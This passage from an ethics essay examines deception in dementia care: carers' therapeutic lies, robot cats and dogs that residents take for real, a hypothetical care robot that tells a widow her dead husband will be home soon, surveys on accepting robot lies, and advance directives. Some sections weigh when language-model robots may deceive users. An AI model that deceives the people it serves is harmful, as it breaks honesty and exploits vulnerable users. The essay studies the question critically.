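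That makes the word "therapeutic" awkward. A lie is supposed to count as therapeutic because the person telling it has the listener's interests in mind, and someone who answers automatically may not be thinking about much. Murray and colleagues found that lies worked when staff were warm and wanted to meet the patient's needs, and did little when staff wanted to finish the medicine round. This is plausible, but the same observer judged both the motive and the result, and usually saw only the next few minutes. When a patient called out for "Mam", a healthcare assistant replied that Mam was at home, and the patient stopped asking. We can't tell from such a short exchange whether the patient later tried to go home to her.

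It is often unclear whom the lie benefits. In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) describe research in Norwegian nursing homes that classes white lies as "informal restraint", along with distraction, pressure, offers and threats. Suppose a care worker finds Joan at the front door and tells her that the bus doesn't come until four. The lie keeps Joan safe and saves the care worker a long argument.

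People with dementia accept some comforting lies. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone found deliberate lying with intent to deceive unacceptable, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in some circumstances. Taken literally, these views are inconsistent, because a white lie is normally meant to deceive, but the participants may have been objecting to selfish lies. The notes to Dresser's *A Tangled Web* (2021) cite interviews in which people with dementia accepted deception that prevents distress, but stressed that lying could reduce their autonomy.

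### Guidelines for lying

The most detailed British guidance comes from an inquiry that the Mental Health Foundation, a UK charity, ran from 2014 to 2016. Its panel of 21 included two people with dementia. Kirtley and Williamson's *What is Truth?* (2016), the inquiry's report, arranges possible responses in a line from the most truthful to the least. Carers should start as close to the whole truth as they can and move along the line only if the truth would cause unnecessary distress. If Joan asks whether anyone has fed Monty, a care worker could:

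- *Tell the whole truth*, by explaining that the cat is a toy and doesn't eat.
- *Look for another meaning*, by asking what Monty used to like, in case Joan is missing him or is hungry herself.
- *Distract her*, by suggesting that they go and see what is for tea.
- *Go along with her*, by agreeing that Monty has had his supper.
- *Lie*. The inquiry keeps this word for falsehoods that the carer initiates, such as calling Joan away from the front door because Monty is crying for her.

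Dresser likewise thinks that well-meant deception can be justified, but that there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help. Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* advises carers to tell a direct lie only when anything else would cause significant physical or psychological harm. It compares such lies to antipsychotic drugs, which also need extreme care. This is a high standard, since doctors normally record and review prescriptions. Kirtley and Williamson do ask carers to write down which responses work and to use them consistently, but the blatant lies on Murray's wards were neither written down nor used consistently.

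The inquiry also distinguishes wellbeing from happiness. Doubt and sadness are part of ordinary life, so a person may sometimes need to hear a painful truth and get help coping with it. Someone whose husband died last week, and who can still take that in for an afternoon, may need to grieve. For someone who has forgotten a death from twenty years ago, hearing the news again may only repeat the shock. Kirtley and Williamson warn carers not to assume that telling the truth will always go badly because it once did, since the person's memory or perception may have changed.

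In the Newcastle model, another British approach, the word "lie" is more acceptable. As Redmalm and colleagues describe it, carers avoid correcting people with severe dementia and use validation, which means responding sympathetically to what they say or do. This can cause difficulty when, for example, a woman insists on visiting her husband, who died years ago, and sympathy may encourage her to put her coat on. The carer may then tell a therapeutic lie, but only sparingly and in the woman's interest. The model distinguishes this from manipulative lying, which makes people passive and easier to manage.

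*Ethical Deception?* goes further, arguing that respect for persons sometimes requires carers to withhold the truth and, in limited circumstances, to lie. It objects that the usual duty to tell the truth is modelled on people without cognitive impairments. The objection is reasonable if the truth would only shock someone again and they could not use it. It is weaker on a morning when Joan turns the cat over and remarks that it is heavy for a toy, because respecting her then would mean agreeing with her.

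### Following a false belief and planting one

The inquiry distinguishes between going along with a belief and initiating one, which explains why the Mental Health Foundation was wary of robot animals. Redmalm and colleagues report that the foundation worried toys imitating living things may confuse people, because the toys can't follow a person's lead and instead impose a false sense of reality. The inquiry takes a similar view of what it calls environmental lies. It would let a care home open a small real shop, but not paint a shop front on a wall to deceive residents.

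There is a case for distinguishing between going along with a resident's false belief and introducing a new one. A resident who believes that her mother is alive may be expressing a need for comfort, or using the memories she has left to make sense of a strange building. A carer who goes along with her has not caused the mistake and may learn what she needs, whereas a carer who introduces a false belief has chosen it, probably because it is useful to the carer.

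But the distinction does not count against all robot pets. In one Swedish home, staff had permanently switched off a resident's robot cat. She praised it for being so calm and kept water and cat food for it in her room. The cat was not imposing anything on her by purring or moving, though its shape presumably helped her see it as a real cat. Kirtley and Williamson also list comfort from a doll that someone takes for a baby among the realities carers should try to understand, although a doll cannot follow anyone's lead either.

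The more serious difficulty is that a robot can make planting a false belief look like following one the resident already holds. A home buys a robot cat that purrs, a resident concludes that it is alive, and staff go along with her because it is her reality. Each care worker can truthfully say that the resident was the first to believe the cat was alive. But the case for following a belief rests on the assumption that it came from the resident, and here much of it came from the home.

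### How Swedish care workers handle robot cats and dogs

Swedish guidance on robots strictly requires staff to be truthful about what a robot can do. To find out what happens in practice, Redmalm and colleagues conducted 93 interviews at 13 nursing homes between 2022 and 2024, mainly with nursing assistants. Robots came up in about two thirds of the interviews. The researchers also observed for one to five days at each of eight homes. They describe three strategies and found that staff rarely kept to just one.

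Only a few care workers consistently told residents the truth. One assistant nurse, who coordinated new technology, introduced the robot cat to one person at a time as a new machine that looks like a cat, and invited them to stroke it. She would also admire the cat as if it were real, but made sure at some point to say that it wasn't. A resident who forgets may need the same introduction several times a day. Another assistant nurse thought it "cruel" to keep showing people the battery slot, and compared it to sitting in the cinema beside someone who explains all the special effects. But a cinema audience knows it is watching a film, while residents don't always know the cat is a robot. The comparison is also an argument only against repeated correction, not against telling the truth once at the start.

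Staff who *stayed vague* waited to see how a resident treated the robot and then played along. Three assistant nurses said this was not tricking anyone, because it was the residents' reality and not their own. One resident was so attached to her robot dog that removing it would have caused "chaos". When it needed cleaning, staff swapped it for an identical one, and they replaced it twice more when it broke down. Redmalm and colleagues note that the staff never told her an outright lie. Still, secretly replacing what she believed was her dog seems at least as deceptive as saying that it had been fed.

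Vagueness is also hard to keep up. Several times, the researchers responded warmly to a resident's remarks about her pet and realised only afterwards that they had helped to make it seem real.

Redmalm and colleagues call the third strategy *lying*, meaning actively creating the illusion. At one home, staff had learned to toss the robot cat gently into a resident's lap so that it seemed to have jumped there. Others asked residents whether they had fed their pets, or made up stories about how the animals had come to the home. Staff and relatives brought bowls and leashes. An assistant nurse said that when one woman died, the cat she loved "joined her on her final journey".

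The danger is that the resident discovers the deception. An assistant nurse had heard from a colleague about a resident who was given a robot cat and believed it was alive. After stroking it for a while, the resident noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. The resident then looked more closely, realised it was a robot, and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The resident now knew that staff had been deceptive, which could make it harder for staff to help this resident wash or take medicine.

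The interviews are better evidence of how staff justify their actions than of how those actions affect residents. Most of the care workers expected correction to cause distress, but the study did not compare residents who heard the truth with residents who didn't. In the Danish home that Felding studied, talk of batteries made Petra's face fall but made Hanne laugh. Redmalm and colleagues also cite hospital research in which staff managed distress without simply agreeing to something false. They steered the conversation elsewhere or found common ground within the patient's version of events.

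Swedish staff often talk about "following" residents or joining them in their reality. This language evidently appeals well beyond Scandinavia, since Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same phrase in the title of *Following Their Realities*, which examines what caregivers in a Confucian country think about deception by social robots.

### A robot that answers questions about the dead

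Unlike a robot cat, a robot that can hold a conversation will eventually have to answer the questions that staff dread. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) invented such a case for a survey reported in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and lives at home with a robot that does chores and monitors her mood. She asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. She has forgotten that he died about three years ago, and hearing about it may bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores her, she will probably ask again. It tells her that he will be home soon.

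In 2015, the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed conditions under which a healthcare robot may lie to a patient. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, the lie must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent.

The lie to Maria may well be in her *best interests* for the next ten minutes. Whether it still is after that depends on how she responds. She may forget the answer and settle down with the television, or she may stay up waiting for Steven. Whether the lie leads to *harm* depends on her response and also on what other people tell her. If her daughter mentions the funeral that evening, Maria may learn that her husband is dead and that the robot misled her.

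The *autonomy* condition is harder to meet because it requires the lie to increase Maria's autonomy, and the lie gives her a false premise for whatever she decides next, such as cooking for two. She may run her own life better when calm than when distraught, and the truth may do little for her autonomy if she will soon forget it. But this shows only that the lie might reduce her autonomy no more than the truth would. Taken strictly, the condition would rule out nearly every comforting lie about the dead.

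*Transparency* with Maria herself would rule out the lie altogether, since she can't be comforted by an answer she knows to be false, but transparency with the people responsible for her is achievable. Her family could agree in advance what the robot may say, and read a record of what it did say. Ideally, Maria would have helped decide this while she still could. Requiring openness only with those responsible for her would still exclude the on-screen pet whose developer kept its disclosure vague "slightly on purpose".

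The robot could also give answers that better meet all four conditions, such as asking Maria whether she is missing Steven or how they met. Rosero and colleagues' story doesn't include such questions because its robot is designed to keep conversation to a minimum. Dreiman's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* (2021) discusses a similar case in which Sam, who has dementia, asks his robot when his mother is coming to visit. His mother died decades ago, and reminding him has made him angry and depressed before. Dreiman would allow the robot to deceive him, but only after it has tried to avoid the question or change the subject.

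Dreiman's rule is that a robot should never deceive someone whose mind is sound, and should never deceive anyone about a matter that greatly affects their care, such as an operation. That leaves deceiving impaired people about small matters, and even this is "rarely warranted". Dreiman contrasts Sam with Sally, who is also 85, whose mother is also dead, and who asks the robot the same question as a joke. Dreiman says that deceiving her would be wrong. But if Sally knows that her mother is dead, a playful reply would not deceive her. Murray and colleagues saw plenty of this kind of banter on their wards, and patients enjoyed it. Because Sam and Sally use the same words, it is hard for the robot to tell which of them is joking.

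### Which robot lies people accept

Rosero and colleagues recruited 498 participants online and gave about a third of them Maria's story. The others read one of two other stories. In the first, a robot housekeeper in a holiday let secretly films a guest. In the second, a robot in a furniture shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, although it has no feelings, and a worried colleague tells it to stop. The stories represent Danaher's three types of deception: external state for Maria's robot, hidden state for the camera, and superficial state for the complaints. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive and how they would justify it.

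| | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called it deceptive | Found it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 6% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 36% |
| False complaints of soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 23% |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the false complaints, but approved of it much more. Those who defended it mostly wrote that it prevented harm or spared her feelings. So people can regard something as deception and still accept it, which counts against trying to settle whether a practice is ethical by deciding whether it is deception. Approval of the lie varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people must have disapproved.

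Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports that most participants thought the secret filming was unjustifiable and about half thought the same of the false complaints. The published counts are lower, at 58 of 161 people for the filming and 38 of 166 for the complaints. Many of the rest gave no clear justification or wrote that the robot was only following its programming.

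The three stories differ in too many other ways to show that people accept robots' lies about the outside world but reject their pretended feelings. The lie to Maria was meant to help her, while the false complaints left a colleague to find someone else for the heavy lifting. Hardly anyone would approve of a robot that lied to Maria about her health to sell her a treatment, though that lie would also misrepresent the outside world. The survey also did not test the most common kind of robot deception in dementia care, in which a robot pretends to have feelings in order to comfort someone. The Korean doll Hyodol does this when it tells its owner that it waited for her all day.

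The wording may also have made the lie seem more acceptable. Participants read that the truth might hurt Maria, that silence would not work and that the robot could not keep asking her doctor, and nobody suggested a gentler answer. Only about two thirds of them clearly identified the lie as the behaviour they were judging. Their average age was 37, and the researchers did not set out to recruit people with dementia or their carers. The results are better evidence of what the general public would tolerate than of what someone in Maria's position would want.

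Participants also said who else they thought had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house. In Maria's story, 132 people named nobody but the robot, and only 36 mentioned a programmer or developer. This is a little worrying, because a robot can't be held accountable for a lie, and somebody either decided that it could tell one or failed to prevent it.

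### When a language model chooses the words

A robot with a fixed script can tell only the lies someone has written for it, so a family or care home could in principle read them all beforehand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compose a new reply each time. Cox and colleagues expect them to make therapeutic lying by robots more feasible. Flexibility matters because a lie such as "he'll be home soon" can lose its effect with use, and a carer then has to think of something else. But Cox and colleagues doubt whether people would accept a robot free to invent its own deceptions, and point out that it might do harm.

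A good lie also depends on knowing the person. Kirtley and Williamson describe a woman with a leg ulcer who believed that men in her loft were putting worms in her veins. A professional who talked to her family learned that workmen had once spent a long time repairing her ceiling after a flood. When she was coping well with the ulcer, she thought the men were there to help her. Without that history, a carer could not have known whether to reassure her that the men had gone. *Truth that Matters* (2023) argues that relatives are uniquely able to tell white lies that uphold the person's identity. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), care staff and therapists report learning by experience which approach works for each resident and situation, often without putting it into words.

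A language model could have some of this knowledge. Joan's son could enter her history, including Monty's death and the name of her street, and the device could store what she says. It might then have more facts about her than an agency worker on a first shift. It would be less likely to have details nobody wrote down, such as that Joan goes quiet before she gets upset. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) wanted a robot to know whether a person "likes being told or asked", but that preference may change during the day.

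The model would also have to determine whom it may deceive, and when. Cox and colleagues see this as a technical problem, since the robot must tell apart people who would benefit from the truth and people whom it would only distress. The robot would insult Sally if it treated her like Sam, and if it made the opposite mistake, it might tell Sam that his mother is dead. A care worker makes such mistakes too, but can see Sam's reaction and try again.

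On the other hand, a robot doesn't get tired or impatient. Alzheimers New Zealand's *When someone asks for mum* blames many poor responses on working conditions, such as fifteen-minute home visits and relatives who have been up half the night. It is hard to be gentle when someone asks the same question for the twentieth time. A robot could ask Maria about Steven twenty times in the same friendly voice, and so avoid some of the lies that tired people tell to end a conversation. If Murray and colleagues are right that a lie succeeds because the listener senses real concern, a robot might do worse than a kind nurse, but it might still do better than an impatient nurse who falsely says that the patient's daughter has phoned and ordered her to take the tablets.

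Families may, for their own sake, want robots to do the lying. Kirtley and Williamson found that relatives often feel guilty about untruths even when these clearly relieve distress. According to Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019), family carers wanted robots to pass on unwelcome messages about diet or medicine and to redirect the person at emotionally difficult times. In the later stages of dementia, they wanted robots to take over some of their interactions with the person to lessen the emotional burden. That is understandable, but guilt is sometimes useful. A daughter who hates telling her mother that her father will be home soon has a reason to look for another answer, whereas a robot can repeat the lie indefinitely without anyone feeling uncomfortable.

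Carers also leave some mistakes alone, which a conversational robot may be poorly suited to do. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports that carers often noticed confusion and deliberately did not correct it. They did not expect a robot to replace human judgement when the risks were higher, and several wanted it to alert them promptly instead. If Joan talks to the cat on her lap about the old days, nobody needs to say anything, but a talking cat that replied as Monty would be replacing her memory with an invented one.

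Talking robots also change who is responsible for a lie. When a care worker tells Joan that Monty has eaten, that is one person's decision, and a colleague can challenge it the next day. A company that allows its model to tell comforting lies makes that decision for everyone who uses the device, including people its staff will never meet. Cox and colleagues note that a single company that records and controls all these conversations may be more exposed to lawsuits when a lie causes distress. The recordings would at least let families see what the robot had said, whereas most families don't know what staff say during the night shift.

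## Deciding for a person with dementia: paternalism, consent and earlier wishes

Other people have made nearly every decision about Joan's cat. Her son bought it, the home let him bring it in, and care workers choose each evening whether to tell her that it is a robot. Their good intentions alone don't entitle them to decide for her. It also matters what Joan can still decide for herself, and how far others should follow the wishes she had before she became ill.

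### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism means stepping in because someone can't choose freely or doesn't know the relevant facts. Hard paternalism means overriding a choice that a competent, informed person has made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism explains the difference with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. Nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist might stop him even then.

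By this standard, a soft paternalist who finds Joan cradling the cat should tell her that it is a machine and see whether she still wants it. If she laughs and goes on stroking it, the paternalist should let her keep it. But while the man at the bridge needs only one warning, Joan may forget hers and need another in ten minutes. By the fourth or fifth, the warnings are themselves a form of interference. Eventually her carers have to guess what she would choose if she could keep the fact in mind.

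Taking robots away can also be paternalistic. A manager who bans robot pets to protect residents from deception is practising hard paternalism towards those residents who know the pet is a robot and want to keep it.

Whether an intervention is soft or hard depends on the person's capacity, meaning their ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Retaining it briefly can be enough. Joan may therefore be able to decide whether she wants a cat on her lap even though she can't manage her money.

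Capacity can also change during the day. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, point out that lucidity fluctuates in dementia, and that many people become more confused, anxious and agitated later in the day, a pattern called sundowning. Suppose a resident named Harold explains at ten in the morning that he finds the robot seal silly and doesn't want it. At five, when he is restless and confused, a care worker puts it on his lap and he strokes it. The staff have overridden a competent refusal by waiting until he could no longer make it, though someone who saw only the afternoon would call this soft paternalism, since Harold couldn't decide and seemed to like the seal. The staff should at least write the refusal down and respect it until he changes his mind while lucid.

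If Harold instead agrees in the morning and pushes the seal away at five, the push should count as a refusal, even if he can't explain it. Kubota and colleagues illustrate the conflict between autonomy and health with a person who refuses to wash and could get an infection if allowed not to. Refusing a seal carries no such risk. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* lists eight ways to influence someone who resists a device, and advises against the last two, deception and coercion, when the device is a robot. Robots don't seem essential for survival, health or hygiene, and more help from care professionals would be better.

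That is a good reason not to force a robot on anyone, but a weaker reason not to deceive them, because often nobody is free to give more help. The paper also expects deception to fail in the near future because robots don't look or behave enough like humans, but a robotic cat only has to resemble a cat.

### Dworkin's argument about Margo

If Joan can't decide, her carers could follow what she wanted in the past or what she seems to want now. The best-known argument for following past wishes comes from Ronald Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. The book discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. Margo painted the same picture over and over, and she enjoyed mystery novels even though her place in the book jumped around from day to day. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

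Dworkin then imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed an advance directive, which is a set of instructions about a person's future medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*). The directive says that if she develops Alzheimer's, doctors should not treat her for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin had two arguments for following the directive.

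One argument is about autonomy. Dworkin thought that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejected the explanation that we should respect people's choices because everyone is the best judge of their own interests, since people also have a right to make choices they know are bad for them, such as smoking. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so on his view the last decision she made while she could should stand. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

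Dworkin's other argument is about what is good for Margo. He distinguished critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole, from experiential interests, which concern how things feel. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual golfer, whose interest in golf is only experiential because people who don't enjoy golf are not making a mistake and their lives are no worse for it. But people whose critical interests go unmet are worse off. Margo's happiness satisfies her experiential interests, while keeping her alive gives her life an ending she had thought would spoil it. Dworkin generally gave critical interests more weight.

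He granted that doctors might have other good reasons to treat Margo as she now wishes, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy, even if it was kind.

Both arguments depend on Margo still being the person who signed the directive. Some philosophers deny that she is, because they think a person survives only as long as important connections of memory and personality remain. If they are right, the directive has no more authority over Margo than a stranger's would. Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, replies that personal identity does survive serious dementia. Most families seem to agree, since they believe the person they visit is still their relative.

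### Dresser's reply

Rebecca Dresser, the law professor who prefers gentler alternatives to comforting lies, gives more weight to the person as she is now. Dresser (1995) argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Healthy people know little about what living with dementia will be like, and Margo can't revise her directive now that she has experienced it. Many people also take life a day at a time and have no settled view of how their life as a whole should go. If doctors withhold the antibiotics, they harm a contented woman who no longer cares about the convictions behind her directive. In a later lecture, reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, she said that people must accept that they can't firmly control their future medical care.

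*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* challenges Dworkin's claim about autonomy more directly. It argues that respecting people's autonomy requires honouring only the desires they have now, so ignoring Margo's directive would not violate her autonomy once she has lost the attitudes behind it.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's view of dementia. She argues that people who can no longer survey their whole lives may still be able to value things, which involves more than wanting them. They can therefore still have critical interests and some capacity for autonomy. If so, a carer can't assume that a person's present convictions are mere whims, and may have to choose between them and the person's earlier ones.

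### A resident who said she would hate to be fooled

Suppose Ruth, a retired chemistry teacher who lives down the corridor from Joan, did express a view on robots before she fell ill. Years ago, while watching a television report about robot seals with her daughter, she said she would hate to be fooled by a toy like that. Ruth now has a robotic cat, believes it is real and loves it.

How Dworkin's view applies here depends on what Ruth meant by "hate". She may have been predicting that she would be miserable, as people do when they say they would hate living in the country. If so, she was wrong, and her daughter has no reason to act on the prediction. Or she may have meant that being fooled, however pleasant it felt, would be a bad way to end a life spent teaching people to check things. Her delight in the cat doesn't count against that. One remark in front of the television is weak evidence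 for either reading. The evidence would be stronger if she had repeated the remark and given reasons, or had always lived by it, for example by insisting on hearing every diagnosis in full.

Dresser's approach starts from Ruth as she is today, and taking away the cat would upset a woman who has forgotten why she ever objected to it. But Ruth would lose a pleasure, whereas Margo would lose her life. Dworkin's concern also carries less weight here, since a false belief about a cat hardly spoils a whole life. And unlike death, removing the cat can be reversed. Ruth's daughter can take it away for an afternoon and bring it back if that goes badly.

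Ruth said that she would hate to be fooled, but she did not say she would hate the cat. Her daughter can introduce it as a robot, and staff can answer her questions about it honestly and avoid making up stories. If she still takes it for a real cat, she has a false belief, but nobody has tried to give her one. This respects much of her earlier wish without taking away anything she enjoys.

The two views conflict only if Ruth can't have both honesty and comfort, perhaps because she weeps whenever someone tells her the cat is a machine. Dresser then seems to have the better case, because Ruth's distress is obvious and it is doubtful that her remark expressed a deep conviction. If she had signed a statement explaining her reasons, the decision would be much closer.

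Even if only present desires count, Ruth may still have her earlier desire. If she gets annoyed when people laugh at her, she probably still dislikes being made a fool of, even if she has forgotten the television report. The resident in the Swedish interviews clearly minded being deceived, since she asked why staff were trying to trick her.

Jaworska's view allows that Ruth may also have acquired new convictions. Suppose she refuses to go to bingo because somebody has to look after the cat. If she thinks she ought to do this, it may be a critical interest, and a reason not to remove the cat. But she values looking after an animal, and she isn't actually doing that, so her conviction is also a reason to find her something living to look after, such as a plant or the birds outside her window.

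Most residents have left no statement about robots. Jongsma and Schweda (2018), in *Return to childhood?*, argue that carers should not equate people with dementia with children, who are at a different point in life, and should take seriously the values and preferences that people have formed over a lifetime. Applied to deception, this suggests judging it by what the person would have chosen in the past. Unlike a small child who believes in Father Christmas, Joan has earlier adult views, and her son may know some of them. If she looked after her own mother through dementia and used to say that her dead father was at work, that is fairly good evidence that she would accept a comforting falsehood herself.

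This test can be applied even if the person never foresaw robotic cats, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. Joan's son wants her to have quiet afternoons, so he will find it easy to believe that she would have wanted them on the same terms.

### Consent, assent and refusal

Someone should first find out whether Joan can make the decision herself, ideally at the time of day when she is clearest. If she can't, a proxy, usually a relative or guardian, decides for her. The Mental Capacity Act requires whoever decides to act in her best interests and to consider her past and present wishes, along with her beliefs and values. The Act leaves that person to weigh her past wishes against her present ones, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser.

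Joan's own reaction still matters when a proxy has agreed. Researchers usually also look for assent, which is agreement in words or behaviour from someone who can't give full consent. Hung, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *It's always happy to see me*, when they took a Japanese robot called LOVOT to a Canadian care home. Relatives agreed in writing, and residents gave spoken assent at each activity. If someone declined or lost interest, the researchers didn't try to persuade them. Two residents withdrew after one session because the robot didn't interest them.

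Some people have no proxy and can't speak for themselves. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mr. Lee, who has advanced dementia and no family or close contacts. The usual rules would exclude him from a study he might enjoy. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others played with the robot, remembered that he liked touching things, and argued for including him. The aide and a researcher checked for consent throughout the sessions by watching for laughter or reaching out, and for signs of discomfort such as turning away.

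This seems a sensible way to find out whether Mr. Lee likes the robot. It can't establish that he knows what the robot is, and staff who hope he will benefit may read too much into a smile. But staff also decide for people when they leave them out. In another home, recreation staff invited only English speakers to sessions with Paro. Mrs. Zhang, who was 85 and spoke Mandarin, used to sit nearby and smile. When a researcher finally invited her over, she hugged and kissed the seal and told it about her white cat.

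A person who does nothing is harder to interpret. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, notes that people now rely on non-verbal signs to judge whether users have consented, and that much of the research takes acceptance for granted. Some people are indifferent to a robot or see no point in it, which Deusdad says may not be a refusal but casts doubt on whether they accept it. A frail person may also be unable to push away a robot as heavy as Paro. It would be safer for staff to treat a lack of response as a reason to take the robot away and try another time.

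Care staff can also use what they know of a person's past. The Irish care professionals and managers in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* all thought it important to match a robot pet to a resident's life history, including whether they liked animals and which kinds. Residents are more likely to welcome a robot chosen this way, but a robot cat that resembles a much-loved pet may also be easier to mistake for a real one.

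Joan can accept the cat afresh every afternoon, but her assent has a more basic limit. She can't agree at the time to being deceived about the cat, because she would have to know the truth to agree. She could only have agreed beforehand, as volunteers do when researchers warn them that an experiment will involve some concealment.

Deusdad suggests that advance directives could cover robots. A useful directive would need to be quite specific, because someone might welcome a robotic cat but object to other uses of robots. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies to Support Elder Care*, interviewers raised the possibility of giving the humanoid robot Pepper a loved one's voice. One older person replied, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." People could specify in a directive whether they want a robot at all, whether carers may let them think it is alive, and whether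 it may imitate someone they know.

### What people say about their own future

In June 2020, Berridge and colleagues asked a panel of American volunteers two questions that such a directive might cover. They report the results in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*. Of the 2,434 people they emailed, 1,082 completed the survey. They analysed 825 of the responses and excluded the rest, mostly because of missing information. Participants were aged 25 to 88, and the average was 64. About a quarter reported memory problems, but they were not living with dementia.

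Survey participants saw pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ. They said whether a talking artificial companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely. They also said how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main supporter letting them believe that such a companion was human.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it would probably or definitely make them less lonely | 42% | 24% | 31% |
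| Somewhat or very uncomfortable with being allowed to believe it was human | 64% | 73% | 69% |

Deception made 44% of respondents very uncomfortable, while only 9% were very comfortable with it. Having memory problems, or a parent with a history of dementia, made no detectable difference. Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were highly confident with computers were more comfortable than others, but Berridge and colleagues can't explain these differences.

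These results apply only indirectly to Joan's cat. Mistaking a machine for a human seems worse than mistaking it for an animal, since people may confide in a human or wait for one to help. The question also didn't mention any benefit. But in the survey by Rosero and colleagues, participants on average approved of a robot's lie that spared Maria the news of her husband's death. People may accept deception when they can see its purpose, or mind it less when it happens to somebody else, but the surveys differ in too many ways to tell. Berridge's participants were also unusually well educated, and about 95% were white.

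Some participants doubted that they could answer. One wrote that it would depend on things like how advanced their dementia was and whether they could talk, and added, "It is hard to decide in a vacuum." Another 16 expected that with dementia they would have no opinion or wouldn't care. They may have been giving others permission to do as they like, or only guessing how they would feel. Ruth's remark is ambiguous in the same way.

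### What people say with a robot in front of them

The LOVOT sessions required less imagination from participants. The robot is 43 centimetres tall, weighs just over four kilograms and rolls on three wheels. It has large eyes and coos when someone strokes it, but does not speak. Hung and colleagues brought two of them, named Mango and Kiwi, to a private care home in British Columbia for four weekly group sessions in autumn 2023. Thirty-six residents took part, only some of whom had dementia. The researchers observed and filmed the sessions and asked residents what they liked and disliked about the robots.

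Many residents enjoyed the robots. Ann, who had mild dementia and had largely stopped talking, put her glasses on Mango and giggled until she cried. Holly, who had mild cognitive impairment, said that human faces can be confusing but that the robot was clear and always happy to see her. Others said the robot was not for them. Some had plenty of visitors and weren't lonely, some had never liked pets, and one was afraid to pick the robot up. Another worried that it might "tell stories about me" to other residents.

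Judy, who had no cognitive impairment, said that the LOVOT robot remembered her. It probably didn't, because LOVOT recognises people by their faces and the researchers had switched off the cameras to protect residents' privacy. Judy had been able to attend a meeting that explained what the robot does. People who can consent to a robot may still misunderstand it, so a false belief alone doesn't show that Joan is incapable of choosing one.

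The same university laboratory also invited people with dementia and their family carers to hold and watch a LOVOT and reflect on it. Abbasian and Ashar report in *Heartstrings and Hardware* that the participants described joy and curiosity, but also hesitation, and questioned whether the robot suited their culture. People with dementia can evidently form and express mixed views about a robot.

The LOVOT sessions and the survey involved different people and different questions, so the contrast between the happy sessions and the gloomy survey does not show that healthy people are wrong about what they will want. The care home researchers asked whether residents liked the robots, while the survey was about being misled, and someone can enjoy a robot and still object to being misled about it. To find out how often people change their minds, researchers would have to question the same people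 before and after they developed dementia.

### What a healthy person's forecast can settle

An earlier statement is least reliable as a prediction of how the person will feel. Someone who has never had dementia can only guess what it is like. Deusdad reports that older adults who don't need care tend to reject companion robots, partly because they fear losing their independence. If Ruth's remark was only a prediction of how she would feel, it was wrong, because she delights in the cat.

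Ruth's earlier wish carries more weight as a statement of what she cared about, because later enjoyment can't prove a value wrong. Understood this way, it can decide matters in which she now has little at stake. If she likes the cat equally well whether staff introduce it as a robot or as a kitten, they have no good reason to ignore what she said. Following her earlier wish is harder to justify if it means she spends her afternoons in tears.

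Joan left no wish, but the survey is weak evidence of what she would have wanted. Nearly three quarters of people her age said they would be uncomfortable being allowed to mistake a machine for a human, which gives her carers some reason to start with honesty. But more than a quarter were comfortable with it, and her son may know which group she would have been in.

People in the early stages of dementia are better placed than Joan or a healthy volunteer, because they know something of what the illness is like and many can still explain what they want. They could keep a robotic cat for a week and then say what others should tell them if they come to think it is alive.

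## Dignity and being treated as a child

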